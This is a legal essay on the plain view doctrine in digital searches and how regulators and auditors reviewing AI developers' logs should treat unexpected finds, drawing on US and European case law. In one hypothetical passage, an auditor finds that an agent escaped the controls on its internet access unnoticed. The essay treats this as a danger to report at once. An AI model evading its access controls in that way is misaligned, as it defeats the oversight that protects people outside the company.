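The auditor who reads 1,500 random messages at the developer's office may take away only those about the danger tests, but one of the others might show that an engineer sold customers' data. The plain view rule in US criminal law lets officers who are lawfully searching for evidence of one crime seize obvious evidence of another. The rule works reasonably well in a house, but in a search of digital files it can undo the limits that a judge wrote into the warrant. US appeals courts have disagreed since 1999 about how to fix this.

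### What the rule requires

The rule took its present form in the Supreme Court's *Horton v. California* (1990). Two men armed with a machine gun and a stun gun had robbed the treasurer of a San Jose coin club. A police sergeant wanted to search Horton's home for the weapons and the stolen goods, but the warrant covered only the stolen goods, including three rings. He did not find the rings, but he found and seized an Uzi, a revolver and two stun guns.

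The Court upheld the seizure and set three conditions. The officer must have reached the place where he sees the item without violating the Fourth Amendment. It must be "immediately apparent" that the item is incriminating. The officer must have a lawful right of access to the item, so one who sees drugs through a window normally can't climb in to get them. The sergeant saw other handguns and rifles in the house but left them there because he had no good reason to connect them with a crime.

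*Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) shows how strict the second condition can be. Police entered an apartment to look for someone who had fired a bullet through its floor. One officer noticed expensive stereo equipment in the otherwise squalid room and moved a turntable to read its serial number, which showed that it was stolen. The Supreme Court held that moving the turntable was a new search that required probable cause, and the officer had only a suspicion. He could have read any number that was already visible. The rule therefore covers what officers see during the search they are authorized to make, but does not allow extra steps to check a hunch.

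Horton's lawyers raised a different objection, that the sergeant had not found the weapons inadvertently. He admitted that he had hoped to find other evidence of the robbery, and in *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971) four justices had written that a plain view discovery must be inadvertent. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court in *Horton*, dropped that condition. He preferred tests that do not depend on an officer's state of mind, and thought an officer's hopes do no harm if the warrant limits where he looks and for how long. For example, if Horton had handed over the rings at the door, the police could not have searched for the weapons.

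This argument works well for houses. An officer looking for a stolen television may not open a drawer too small to hold it, and he must stop searching once he finds it. These limits apply without a judge having to impose them.

### Why the rule fails to limit digital searches

Files have no such limits. Suppose a warrant lets the police search a computer for a drug dealer's accounts:

1. The accounts could be in any file, because a suspect can give a file a misleading name or change its type.
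2. The police may therefore open every file, at least briefly, to see whether it contains accounts.
3. When they open a file, they see what is in it, and they are looking at it lawfully.
4. If it is obviously evidence of some other crime, they may keep it.

Each step is reasonable, but together they turn a warrant for one dealer's accounts into permission to look at everything he has stored. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc.* (2010) gives the example of a file called "pesto.recipe" that contains blackmail photographs. The search also has no natural end, since an officer who has found one set of accounts can't be sure there isn't another. The more data officers seize, the more comes into plain view, so the rule gives them an incentive to take too much.

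The Supreme Court has not decided how plain view applies to digital files, but it has accepted in other cases that the quantity of digital records can change the law. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, although they may search his pockets without one. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that even an ordinary phone could hold millions of pages of text. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a man's location records from his phone companies. Under the third-party doctrine, people normally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to these records, which averaged 101 locations a day and so gave a detailed picture of the man's life.

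The third case is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, apparently while talking on a mobile phone. Police got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 devices within 150 metres of the credit union. It then gave them two hours of location data for nine of those devices, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

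Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected any minimum amount. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Google's location service. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

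Justice Jackson would have held the warrant invalid. It directed officers to "attempt to narrow down" the list of devices between steps but gave them no criteria. They first asked for further data on all 19 devices, and cut the number to nine only because Google insisted. Even then, the data for three of the nine showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. This resembles the plain view problem, because police looking for one robber saw the private movements of people who had only been nearby. A developer that receives a demand for users' conversations might not insist on narrowing it the way Google did.

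*Chatrie* probably matters more for those users than for the developers, whose own training logs it does much less to protect. The majority compared location records with emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. A long conversation with a chatbot about one's marriage seems similar. Police may well need a warrant to read it, and a regulator that wants conversations linked to named users could face the same argument. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, but leaves open whether anyone can write a valid geofence warrant.

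### Ten baseball players

The most important case on plain view in digital searches began in 2002, when federal agents were investigating Balco, a San Francisco Bay Area laboratory they suspected of supplying steroids to baseball players. That year, the players' union agreed to drug tests for every player. The results would be anonymous and confidential, and their only purpose was to show whether more than 5% of players tested positive, which would lead to more tests in later seasons. Comprehensive Drug Testing, the company that ran the programme, kept the list of names and results.

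The agents learned that ten players had tested positive. They obtained a subpoena for all of the company's baseball testing records, and the company and the union asked a court to quash it. That same day, the government went to a different court and obtained a search warrant limited to the ten players.

The warrant application explained at length how people can disguise, encrypt or booby-trap files. Nobody suspected the company of doing this, and the application did not mention that the company had promised to keep the data intact until the court ruled on the subpoena. The magistrate judge allowed the agents to take far more than ten players' records, on the condition that computer specialists sort the data first and keep the rest from the investigators.

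When the agents arrived, the company's staff offered to give them everything about the ten players. The agents rejected the offer and copied a folder known as the Tracey Directory. It held thousands of files, with test results for hundreds of other baseball players and for people from thirteen other sports organisations. A computer specialist was there but did not separate the ten players' records from the rest. The lead agent went through a spreadsheet himself, picked out everyone who had tested positive, and used what he learned to get more warrants. The government later admitted that it had taken the folder to "briefly peruse it" for anything beyond the warrant.

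The government argued that the other players' results were in plain view once the agent opened the folder. Three trial judges disagreed, and between them they ordered the government to return the records and quashed its later subpoenas. A panel of three appeal judges partly sided with the government, but eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit reheard the case and ruled against the government in August 2009. They reasoned that if officers must open every file and may keep whatever they see, they will always have a reason to seize more folders and computers.

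The 2009 opinion also gave magistrate judges, who issue most federal search warrants, a set of rules for future cases:

- The government should give up any reliance on plain view in digital searches.
- Specialists or an independent third party should separate the relevant data from the rest, and government specialists should promise not to tell investigators what else they saw.
- The government should disclose the real risk that someone will destroy the data, and any earlier attempts to get it.
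- The method of searching should be one that finds only the information for which there is probable cause.
- The government should destroy or return everything else, and report to the judge what it has kept.

These rules lasted about a year. Elena Kagan, then the government's chief lawyer before the Supreme Court, argued that they were deterring prosecutors from seeking new warrants, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Electronic Search Procedures* (2010). In September 2010 the Ninth Circuit issued a revised opinion that kept the result but left out the rules. Chief Judge Kozinski moved them to a concurrence, a separate opinion that only four of the other ten judges joined. The rules are therefore advice that magistrate judges are free to ignore.

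Judge Bea reasoned more simply that the other players' test results were not in plain view because the agent had chosen to display everyone's. The spreadsheet first showed the players' names, and the agent had to scroll right to see the results. He could have copied the ten players' rows into a blank spreadsheet and scrolled right there. This is the best idea in the case for records that come in rows, such as access logs, because it needs neither a new legal doctrine nor an independent expert. It is less useful for message threads and transcripts, because someone usually has to read them to know what they are about.

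The players were harmed, because by the summer of 2009 newspapers had named several who were said to have tested positive in the confidential programme. The judges also worried that the union would find it harder to get its members to agree to future tests. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to run a safety test that no law requires if the results could be exposed.

### Carey, Williams and Mann

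Three other appeals courts faced the problem when police looking for evidence of one crime found child abuse images. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Carey* (1999), a detective in Kansas had a warrant to search two computers for evidence of drug dealing. He searched for words such as "money" and "accounts" and found nothing, then opened an image file and saw child pornography. He downloaded about 244 image files and spent five hours on them before going back to look for drug records.

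The court threw out the images. It relied heavily on the detective's testimony, which made clear that after the first file he expected each of the others to contain similar images. He had stopped looking for drug evidence and should have asked for a second warrant. He had plenty of time to do so because the computers were already at the police station. Judge Baldock agreed but called the case extremely close. He would have allowed the evidence if the detective had kept looking for drug records and continued to come across the images.

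In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Williams* (2010), police searched a church member's home for evidence of threats and computer harassment after the church's school received emails threatening to molest boys whom the writer named. An FBI agent later opened a DVD labeled as quarantined virus files and found more than a thousand small images of boys, about 39 of which were child pornography. The court held that the warrant covered the images and that, even if it did not, they were in plain view.

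Only the second reason matters here. The court wrote that a computer search must allow "at least a cursory review of each file" and that what the agent hoped to find did not matter. Welty (2010), in *Computer Searches and Plain View II*, notes that this contradicts *Carey*, which required the discovery to be accidental. The Fourth Circuit read precedent more accurately, because the Supreme Court had dropped that requirement in *Horton*. But its approach accepts all four steps of the problem and offers no solution. The court kept to this approach in *United States v. Cobb* (2020), where it declined to exempt computer searches from the plain view rule.

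In *United States v. Mann* (2010), the Seventh Circuit kept the plain view doctrine for computer searches but told officers to keep those searches narrow. Mann had hidden a camera in a women's locker room, and police had a warrant to search his computers for locker-room images. The detective used software that compared every file with a library of known files, most of them child pornography, and flagged the matches. The court admitted the images he had found while looking for locker-room pictures. It objected to his opening four flagged files, because he already knew from the flags that they were outside the warrant.

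*Mann* is the most useful of the three decisions for anyone searching AI records, because the court considered what the search tool was set to find. Chief Judge Kozinski's concurrence also focuses on the tool. The government can use hashing tools to recognise known illegal files without opening them, and he thought it should not run those tools unless the warrant specifically allows it.

The safest practice for police is much the same in all these courts. Lexipol's *United States v. Loera*, an article for police officers, observes that judges are less likely to suppress the evidence when officers spend little time on the unexpected files and return to the authorised search. An officer who wants to look for more can use the first discovery to ask for a new warrant. This prevents unauthorised searches like the five-hour one in *Carey*, but the officer still benefits from having opened the first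 file.

### Kerr's proposal and the replies

The law professor Orin Kerr had argued for taking that benefit away. His 2005 article *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World*, which Williams's lawyers relied on, explained that the Fourth Amendment had developed around physical barriers. Judges controlled when the police could open a door or a box, and that largely determined what the police could do inside. Controlling entry achieves little with a computer, because the police copy the whole drive and then search the copy in a laboratory for as long as they like.

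Kerr saw problems with judging a search by why an officer opened a file, which is hard to prove, and with having a judge write search instructions in advance, since the judge can't predict what the computer will contain. He would instead let the police search widely, but narrow or even abolish the plain view rule for what they find. They could use evidence outside the warrant only if they had another lawful source for it or would have found it anyway, so they would have little reason to look for unrelated evidence. Kerr later developed the idea into a use restriction, a rule limiting what officials may do with records after they have obtained them. He did so while the courts were considering the case of an accountant named Ganias, whose unrelated files investigators had kept for years.

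The most serious objection is that guilty people would go free, including some who are dangerous. In *Carey*, *Williams* and *Mann* the unexpected files were all images of abused children. Kozinski's waiver comes close to requiring an officer to forget such files, and that requirement would be very hard to defend. But these files are unusual because possessing them is a crime and anybody can see what they are. A legislature could make an exception for them and still bar the use of an ambiguous email about tax.

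Judge Callahan, who dissented in part in the baseball case, objected that no Supreme Court precedent called for abandoning the plain view rule, and preferred to let it develop case by case. She also thought that agencies would have to pay for extra specialists to sort the data. Her caution about changing technology was reasonable in 2010, but sixteen years of separate cases have not produced a common rule. David Ziff argued in a 2005 law review note that the traditional Fourth Amendment rules could handle digital searches. Behar, in *An Exception to an Exception*, proposes restoring the requirement that the discovery be inadvertent, but only for computers. That requirement would have stopped the detective in *Carey*, who was unusually honest about what he was looking for, but an officer who had read the decision would know to testify that he was looking for drug records the whole time.

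Kerr disliked how the Ninth Circuit adopted something close to his idea. National Review quotes him calling the 2009 opinion "free-wheeling". He was right about the method, since the court could have decided the case without the new rules, as it showed a year later. His argument about incentives still seems correct, and the agent's search through the Tracey Directory is the best evidence for it.

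### How far the problem reaches regulators

Plain view is an exception to the warrant requirement. A regulator that gets documents through a valid demand does not need the exception, because its demand did not require a warrant. If the FTC asks a developer for its marketing materials and finds a different deception from the one it was investigating, it can normally use those materials. The new violation does not have to be obvious, as it would for police relying on plain view, so US agencies have more freedom than the police in this respect.

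The main protection in a document demand is that the developer does the searching, so officials see little outside the demand's scope unless that scope is as broad as in the Meta cases. That protection disappears when officials look for themselves, by inspecting a company's systems or getting direct access to a log or a model, or when an auditor reads a random sample on their behalf.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court dealt with crimes found during an inspection. Police officers inspecting Burger's junkyard asked for his licence and for the book in which he was supposed to record the vehicles he bought. He had neither. They then copied the identification numbers of vehicles and parts, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. New York's highest court had ruled for Burger because it thought the inspection law served mainly to catch criminals.

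The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a state may fight car theft with both inspections and criminal penalties, and that an inspection does not become illegal because the inspectors find evidence of a crime. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that Burger had already admitted breaking the inspection rules before the officers began to look around, so they could only have been looking for crimes. His argument about the facts is strong. The majority saw no sign that the inspection was a pretext, but its reasoning gives officials little incentive to stop once they have answered their original question.

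Under *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), officials may enter a burnt building to find out what caused the fire. If they come to believe it was arson and want to search further for evidence to use in a prosecution, they need an ordinary criminal warrant. An AI regulator that came to investigate an accident and found signs of fraud could sensibly follow the same rule. This matters in practice for Florida's parallel civil and criminal investigations of OpenAI.

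### Dow Benelux and Deutsche Bahn

European competition law restricts the use of unexpected discoveries more than American law does. In *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those stated in the inspection decision, because the duty to state a purpose would otherwise protect nobody. But if officials happen to find signs of another infringement, the Commission may open a new inquiry to verify or complete the information.

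The Commission therefore can't use the first document directly to prove the second infringement, but it can use it to justify a second inspection. In a later plastics case, *Limburgse Vinyl Maatschappij* (2002), the Court added that the Commission may request the same document again in the new inquiry and then rely on it. The protection seems rather thin, since the company ends up handing over the same document. But the Commission has to write a second decision stating the suspicion behind it, and the company can challenge that decision in court.

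*Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) concerns inspectors who only appeared to find documents by chance. In March 2011 the European Commission inspected the German railway company because it suspected a subsidiary of selling other companies in the group unfairly cheap electricity for trains. Before the inspection, the Commission had also told its officials about a complaint against a different subsidiary, which ran freight terminals. The officials found documents about the terminals during the search. The Commission ordered a second inspection on that subject while the first was still going on, and later a third.

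The Court of Justice annulled the decisions ordering the second and third inspections. It held that the Commission may give its inspectors background information only about the subject of the inspection they are carrying out. By telling them about the terminals, the Commission had in effect sent them to look for evidence that the first decision did not mention.

An American court following *Horton* would not have considered the inspectors' state of mind. The Court of Justice did, but it did not have to guess, because it could establish that the Commission had briefed them. Relying on a provable fact like this answers much of Justice Stevens's objection to tests that depend on an officer's state of mind. It also suggests an easy safeguard for AI inspections. Officials should write down what they told the people who will read the records, and keep the note in case the developer challenges a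 discovery.

These judgments concern competition law, and Article 75a of the EU AI Act allows wider later use than *Dow Benelux*, which limited use to the single stated purpose. A developer could argue that the older principle still applies because it follows from the duty to state the purpose of an inspection. Nobody knows yet whether a court would agree.

### Three discoveries in the transcripts

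Suppose the access log in the worked example shows someone using the new model before the date of the test report. The developer replies that those early runs were part of the tests. To check, the regulator has an auditor read the transcripts of the runs, who comes across three other things. An employee had pasted patient records from a hospital, one of the developer's customers, into the model to fix a software fault. In another run, the model recited several pages of a recent novel. In a third, an agent found a way around the controls on its internet access, and nothing suggests that anyone noticed or closed the gap.

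The plain view rule would work badly for these three finds. It covers things that are obviously evidence of a crime, which suits drugs and guns. The novel may be evidence of copyright infringement, but the developer may have a licence or a fair use defence. To find out, the auditor would have to look at contracts and training data, which would be a further search, like moving the turntable in *Hicks*. The patients' records look worse, although the hospital may have given permission. The agent's escape route is the most alarming of the three but might not break any law, so the rule would give the auditor the least right to seize it.

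For each of the three, it makes more sense to ask what anyone would lose if the auditor said nothing and the authorities found out later through a proper demand of their own. A single rule would be simpler, but letting the regulator use everything gives officials a reason to ask for transcripts they don't need, and making the auditor keep quiet about everything would leave a dangerous agent running because a regulator had asked about something else.

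The auditor should leave the novel out of the report. Very little would be lost, because the author or publisher can test the model once it is on sale, and can sue and ask for the training data, as newspapers have done with OpenAI. A safety regulator doesn't need to know about it. If auditors passed on such discoveries, every safety audit would also serve as free research for copyright plaintiffs, and developers would fight harder over each transcript.

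The patients are in a weaker position because they don't know that anything has happened and so can't complain. The auditor should tell the developer in writing, which makes it hard for the developer to say later that it didn't know. In Europe, a company responsible for personal data must normally report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. If the developer was handling the data for the hospital, it has to tell the hospital without undue delay. If the developer does nothing, the auditor could tell the data protection authority that there may have been a breach, without handing over the records, and the authority could open its own inquiry, which is roughly what *Dow Benelux* allows.

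The auditor should report the escape route to the developer immediately and to the regulator the same day, without waiting for a new inquiry, and should give both the part of the transcript that shows how the agent got out. The regulator should be able to use it straight away to make the developer close the gap. A few days' delay doesn't matter for a fine, so if the regulator wants to fine the developer for poor controls, it can make a separate demand for the records, giving the discovery as its reason, and order the developer to preserve them in the meantime.

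A regulator could abuse this exception by calling almost anything an AI does a danger, so the access order should define "danger" before anyone starts reading. SB 53's threshold for urgent reports, an imminent risk of death or serious injury, may be too narrow, because an agent with unnoticed internet access has not necessarily put anyone in imminent danger. A better definition might be an ongoing problem that could seriously harm people outside the company. The auditor should also not repeat the detective's mistake in *Carey* by opening more transcripts to look for other escapes without a new demand.

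Software may do much of this reading. A regulator could tell a language model to report only the runs that bear on the date of the tests, along with any continuing danger that meets the definition. No person would then see the novel or the patients' records. This would extend Judge Bea's blank spreadsheet method to documents that are not arranged in rows. But the same model could just as easily search every transcript for anything that might be an offence under any law, at little cost. The access order should therefore include the model's exact instructions, and the developer should be able to object to them before the search begins.

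## Limits on filtering, keeping and sharing what was obtained

When the regulator takes copies of a developer's messages and logs, the developer loses control of them. Officials might keep them for years, search them again for a different reason or hand them to a prosecutor. An access order can restrict all three, though the law on what happens to records afterwards is less settled than the law on obtaining them.

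### Filter teams

Some records are off limits even if they would answer the question. US law protects a client's confidential communications with a lawyer (attorney-client privilege) and papers that lawyers prepare for litigation (work product). When an agency demands documents, the developer's own lawyers remove these first and normally give the agency a list of what they withheld. When officers seize whole computers under a warrant, nobody has removed the protected material beforehand, so the Justice Department often uses a filter team of people with no part in the investigation, who take it out before the investigators see the rest. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) notes that courts did little to police these teams until recently.

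The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Under Seal* (2019) shows what can go wrong. Federal agents suspected a Baltimore lawyer of obstructing their investigation of a client. A magistrate judge approved a search of the lawyer's firm and, at the same time, a filter team of prosecutors, support staff, forensic examiners, and tax and drug agents. The firm had no chance to object beforehand. The agents copied the lawyer's entire mailbox, about 52,000 emails, of which only 116 were to or from the client or mentioned the client's surname. They had refused the firm's request to copy only emails containing that name or other relevant terms.

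The team could send anything it considered unprivileged straight to the investigators, without asking the firm or a court. Many of the other emails were about other clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting for unrelated crimes. The government never promised not to rely on the plain view rule against those clients.

The Fourth Circuit stopped the review. It held that deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, that the magistrate should have heard the firm before approving the team, and that she had not properly weighed the confidentiality owed to clients. Filter teams also make mistakes. One gave investigators tapes of conversations between lawyer and client in the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama. Another disclosed thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors in a separate Maryland case.

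The ruling does not forbid every government filter team. While the appeal was pending, the trial court changed the rules so that nothing could reach the investigators without approval from the firm or a judge. Judge Rushing noted in a concurrence that the majority had not said this version took over the judge's job. But officials would still have read nearly 52,000 emails that had nothing to do with the client. According to the defence lawyers' magazine *For the Defense*, the Third Circuit has since distinguished the ruling, and a jury acquitted the lawyer.

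The appeals court gave the work to the magistrate judge, who held the files under seal. The court would also have accepted a special master, a neutral person whom a court appoints to do part of its work. A New York judge had appointed one in 2018 to sort papers agents had seized from Michael Cohen, President Trump's former lawyer.

The magistrate had to return everything unrelated to the client before checking the rest for privilege. This order is much better because it could leave little more than 116 emails to check. The government had objected that giving the firm search terms would reveal what investigators were looking for. That is a fair worry when a lawyer is suspected of obstruction, but a regulator that has stated its question has already told the developer what it is looking for.

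### Lawyers' letters in Europe

Privilege is narrower in EU competition cases. The European Court of Justice's *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982) protects a company's letters to and from its lawyers, because people must be able to consult a lawyer freely. A later court order (reproduced by Trans-Lex) restates the two conditions: the communication must serve the client's right of defence, and the lawyer must be independent rather than the client's employee. The 1982 judgment also covers only lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, so on a strict reading it doesn't protect advice from a San Francisco law firm.

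In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals* (2010), the company claimed privilege for emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the claim, holding that an in-house lawyer is not in the same position as an external one, whatever professional guarantees he has. National competition authorities apply their own countries' rules, as WilmerHale's *No legal privilege in EU competition law investigations for in-house lawyers* points out, and some of those rules protect communications with in-house lawyers. The European Commission could also obtain an email that the FTC could not. A court would probably apply similar rules to an AI Act inspection, though none has yet had to decide.

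The EU has a better procedure for disputes than a filter team, because no official reads a document while the claim of privilege is in dispute. In an earlier ruling in Akzo's case, in 2007, the EU's lower court held that a company can refuse inspectors even a brief look at a document if that would reveal privileged contents. The inspectors may take away a copy in a sealed envelope, but no one may open it until the Commission has formally rejected the claim of privilege and given the company time to go to court.

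In *Vinci Construction et GTM Génie Civil et Services c. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered much larger seizures. French competition officials had taken employees' entire email accounts from two construction companies in 2007, including lawyers' letters and messages outside the investigation. The Court did not consider the seizures indiscriminate, but it found a violation because the French judge who reviewed them checked only whether the officials had followed the formalities, despite knowing that the files included lawyers' letters. White & Case's *Dawn raids under scrutiny again* (2015) explains that the judge should have reviewed the documents in detail and ordered the return of any the officials were not entitled to have.

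The Court therefore tolerates broad copying if an independent person actually sorts the copies afterwards. It upheld another French seizure in 2017 because the safeguards had worked in practice, according to Mondaq's *Janssen Cilag SAS v France*. In *Sérvulo v Portugal* (2015), which Lexploria summarises, investigators searched a financial law firm's computers for 35 keywords, including "payments" and "swap". A judge deleted about 850 files before the investigators analysed the remaining 89,000 files and 29,000 emails. The Court found no violation, although the judge had removed less than 1% of the material. It is hard to tell from that figure how careful the check was.

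### Safety advice and users' conversations

Privilege disputes are likely at AI companies because safety staff and lawyers write many documents together. They have to decide, for example, whether a test result must be reported and how to describe an incident to the public. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege covers communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A regulator can therefore get a test score even if an engineer emailed it to the company's lawyer, but it can't get the lawyer's reply about what the score means legally. When a document contains both facts and legal advice, someone has to separate them.

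A company may also have its lawyers commission an investigation, hoping to protect the report from disclosure. Capital One, an American bank, did this after a hacker stole the data of about 100 million people in 2019. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. By that reasoning, a developer that has publicly promised to run a danger test can't protect the results just by having a lawyer request the test.

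A developer sometimes wants to show a regulator its legal advice, perhaps to prove that it took a risk seriously. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that does so voluntarily generally loses the privilege against everyone else too, including people suing it, so a refusal to show the advice is weak evidence of guilt.

Users' conversations are harder to filter because the developer doesn't know which of them are protected. A lawyer may have pasted a client's statement into a chatbot, and the privilege belongs to the client, who doesn't know that a regulator is asking for conversations. The developer can search its own mail for the names of its law firms, but it can't list every lawyer who uses its product. Software could flag conversations that look like legal work, but a person would have to read the doubtful ones. It is safer to collect conversations only when the question requires them.

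### Keeping complete copies

A filter limits what investigators see at first, but someone may still have the complete copies. In 2003 the US Army was investigating a Connecticut contractor for false billing. Agents had a warrant for the records of the contractor and a related company, but they copied everything on three computers belonging to the companies' accountant, Stavros Ganias, whom nobody suspected at the time. The copies included his own financial records and many other clients' files. He later said an agent had assured him they would purge the irrelevant files, though the trial court made no finding about this.

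The agents did not open the accounts until late 2004, and at first they looked only at those of the two companies. In 2005 an agent of the IRS, which had joined the case, came to suspect from paper files and bank records that Ganias had evaded tax himself. She asked for his consent to search his own accounts on the copies, got no answer, and obtained a second warrant in April 2006. By then the copies were almost two and a half years old, and they were the only place where many of his original entries survived, because he had corrected more than 90 errors in his books two days after the first search. A jury convicted him of tax evasion, and he received a two-year sentence.

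In 2014 three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by keeping the unrelated files for so long. Two of them also threw out the evidence. The full court reheard the case and, in *United States v. Ganias* (2016), upheld the conviction because the agents had relied on the second warrant in good faith. One judge dissented. The court did not decide whether the agents had been entitled to keep the copies.

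The court did list reasons for keeping a complete copy. A computer stores a file in scattered fragments, and extracting it can change or lose information. Investigators may need to prove that something is absent, such as a virus that a suspect blames for the crime. Defendants may want the whole copy so that their own experts can challenge the evidence. One of the Army's agents gave a worse reason when he testified that "you never know what data you may need in the future". A time limit should prevent officials from keeping records just in case they become useful.

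There are good reasons to keep a copy of the records, but none require the investigators to hold it themselves. A neutral custodian could hold one sealed copy with its hash, and the investigators could delete their working copies when they finish. An AI developer will usually still have the originals, and a hash taken on the day of access would reveal any later change to them. But a hash can't restore the old version, so the sealed copy is worth having if anyone might alter the records, as Ganias did with his accounts.

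Some magistrate judges have issued warrants that limit how long police may keep a computer. Kerr criticised setting such limits in advance, and *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges* defends the practice. For a regulator's order, a deadline seems plainly better than waiting for a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. A developer should also ask in writing for its records back. The Second Circuit noted more than once that Ganias had never done so.

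### Limiting use

Kerr's *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015) proposes a use restriction on non-responsive data, meaning seized data that the warrant does not cover. Officers have to copy and search more than the warrant covers to be sure of finding the evidence, so it is reasonable for them to hold the extra files. Kerr argues that once officers use those files for something else, that need no longer justifies holding them, and the seizure ordinarily becomes unreasonable.

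Oregon's Supreme Court adopted much of this under its state constitution in *State v. Mansor* (2018). A father had called emergency services because his baby son was not breathing, and the boy later died. The father told a detective that he had searched the internet for advice just before the call. The court read the warrant as allowing police to look for that day's internet history, but the examiners went back more than six years and searched for words such as "abuse". A jury convicted the father of murder.

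The court accepted that examiners would inevitably see other material and did not confine them to particular folders. But it held that the state could not use at trial anything the warrant had not authorised the examiners to look for, unless some other exception applied. It reversed the convictions. Kerr welcomed the rule but regretted its effect in this case.

A court can enforce such a rule only if it knows how the search took place. In *State v. Turay* (2023), police had a warrant to search a phone for nine categories of data, and the Oregon Supreme Court found five of them too vague. The state then had to prove that its evidence did not come from the unlawful part of the search. The court sent the case back to the trial court because nobody had recorded how the detective found the messages and photographs. A regulator under a use restriction should therefore log every search it runs.

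The Michigan Supreme Court's *People v Hughes* (2020) limits later searches of data police already hold. Police had taken Kristopher Hughes's phone under a warrant for evidence of drug dealing and extracted more than 2,900 text messages. About a month later, a prosecutor in a separate robbery case had a detective search the same data for the victim's number, an alleged accomplice's number and several names. The searches found 19 calls between Hughes and the alleged accomplice on the night of the robbery. Two juries had failed to agree, partly because some jurors didn't believe the alleged accomplice, but a third convicted Hughes after prosecutors used the calls and messages to support her account.

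The court held unanimously that a search must be "reasonably directed" at evidence of the crime in the warrant. The searches for evidence of robbery did not meet this standard, so the police needed a second warrant. Michigan judges still apply this rule, and Michigan Courts' *Scope of Search Warrant* quotes the court's warning that the mere possibility of hidden evidence does not always justify reading everything.

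Under *Hughes*, officials can return to old data if they persuade a judge that they have good reason. *Mansor* may be much stricter, since Oregon's Court of Appeals has read it as preventing police from using an accidental discovery even to get another warrant. For most purposes, the Michigan rule in *Hughes* is the better model for a regulator because it lets officials ask a second question if they can justify it. European competition law treats unexpected finds in roughly the same way.

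### When exposure is the harm

Broad collection with strict limits on use is easiest to justify when nobody can tell beforehand which records contain the answer. Kerr's point about incentives also applies here, since a developer has less to fear from handing over irrelevant files if officials gain nothing by reading them.

But reading a private file can do harm even if nobody uses it in court. The Fourth Circuit was not persuaded that the filter team could ignore signs of other clients' crimes. It wrote that the team's review "cannot be undone", and the agents might find it hard to keep what they had read from their superiors. An official who has read about a second offence also knows where to look for independent proof, and a court would struggle to establish what prompted the search. A use restriction also does not protect the file from a hacker who breaks into the agency.

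Folberg (2020), in *Search Warrants for Digital Speech*, argues that limiting what the government may search or use conflicts with American prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that helps the accused. This conflict matters less for a developer, which can search its own files for helpful evidence, than for one of its former engineers who is personally charged. An exception for evidence that the accused wants to use would partly solve this problem.

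A use restriction therefore works fairly well for records that cause harm mainly when used as evidence, such as engineers' messages about another project. It offers much less protection for model weights, descriptions of unfixed security flaws or a user's account of an illness, which cause damage as soon as the wrong person reads or copies them. For those records, the order has to limit what officials collect.

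### Sharing with other authorities

Records obtained for one inquiry can easily reach an agency with a different interest. In the Ganias case, the Army's agents called in the IRS after the paper files they held raised suspicions, and later gave it one of their two working sets of the copied drives. The Second Circuit asked the parties about keeping and searching the copies, but not about sharing them.

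American law lets civil and criminal investigators cooperate a good deal. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), food and drug officials sent a company written questions in a civil case, and prosecutors later used the answers to convict two of its executives. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It might have decided differently if the government had brought the civil case solely to get evidence for a prosecution, or had failed to warn the company that it was considering prosecution. The executive who answered could have invoked his right not to incriminate himself, which a company does not have.

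*United States v. Stringer* (2008) went further. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) questioned a technology company's executives while quietly helping prosecutors build a criminal case. SEC staff asked court reporters not to mention the prosecutor in front of the executives' lawyers. The trial judge dismissed the charges, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated them because the SEC's standard form had warned that prosecutors might get the evidence, and its staff had not lied. An OpenAI employee who answers questions in Florida's civil investigation should assume that the state's criminal investigators may read the answers.

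Federal law allows the FTC to give documents obtained by compulsion to other federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential and use them only for official law enforcement. This restriction is much looser than the purpose clause in Article 75a of the EU AI Act, since almost any investigation counts as official law enforcement. The FTC can also share documents with foreign agencies that promise confidentiality and are investigating conduct similar to what the FTC polices. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. A judge in the developer's own country can do little if a foreign agency breaks its promise.

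Members of the public may also request the records. Documents that a company gives the FTC in response to a civil investigative demand are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records. For other federal agencies, the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. State laws vary. In Florida, the exemption for criminal investigative records lasts only while the investigation is active, although separate exemptions may still cover trade secrets. A developer should mark its confidential records before handing them over and ask the agency to notify it of any request in time to object.

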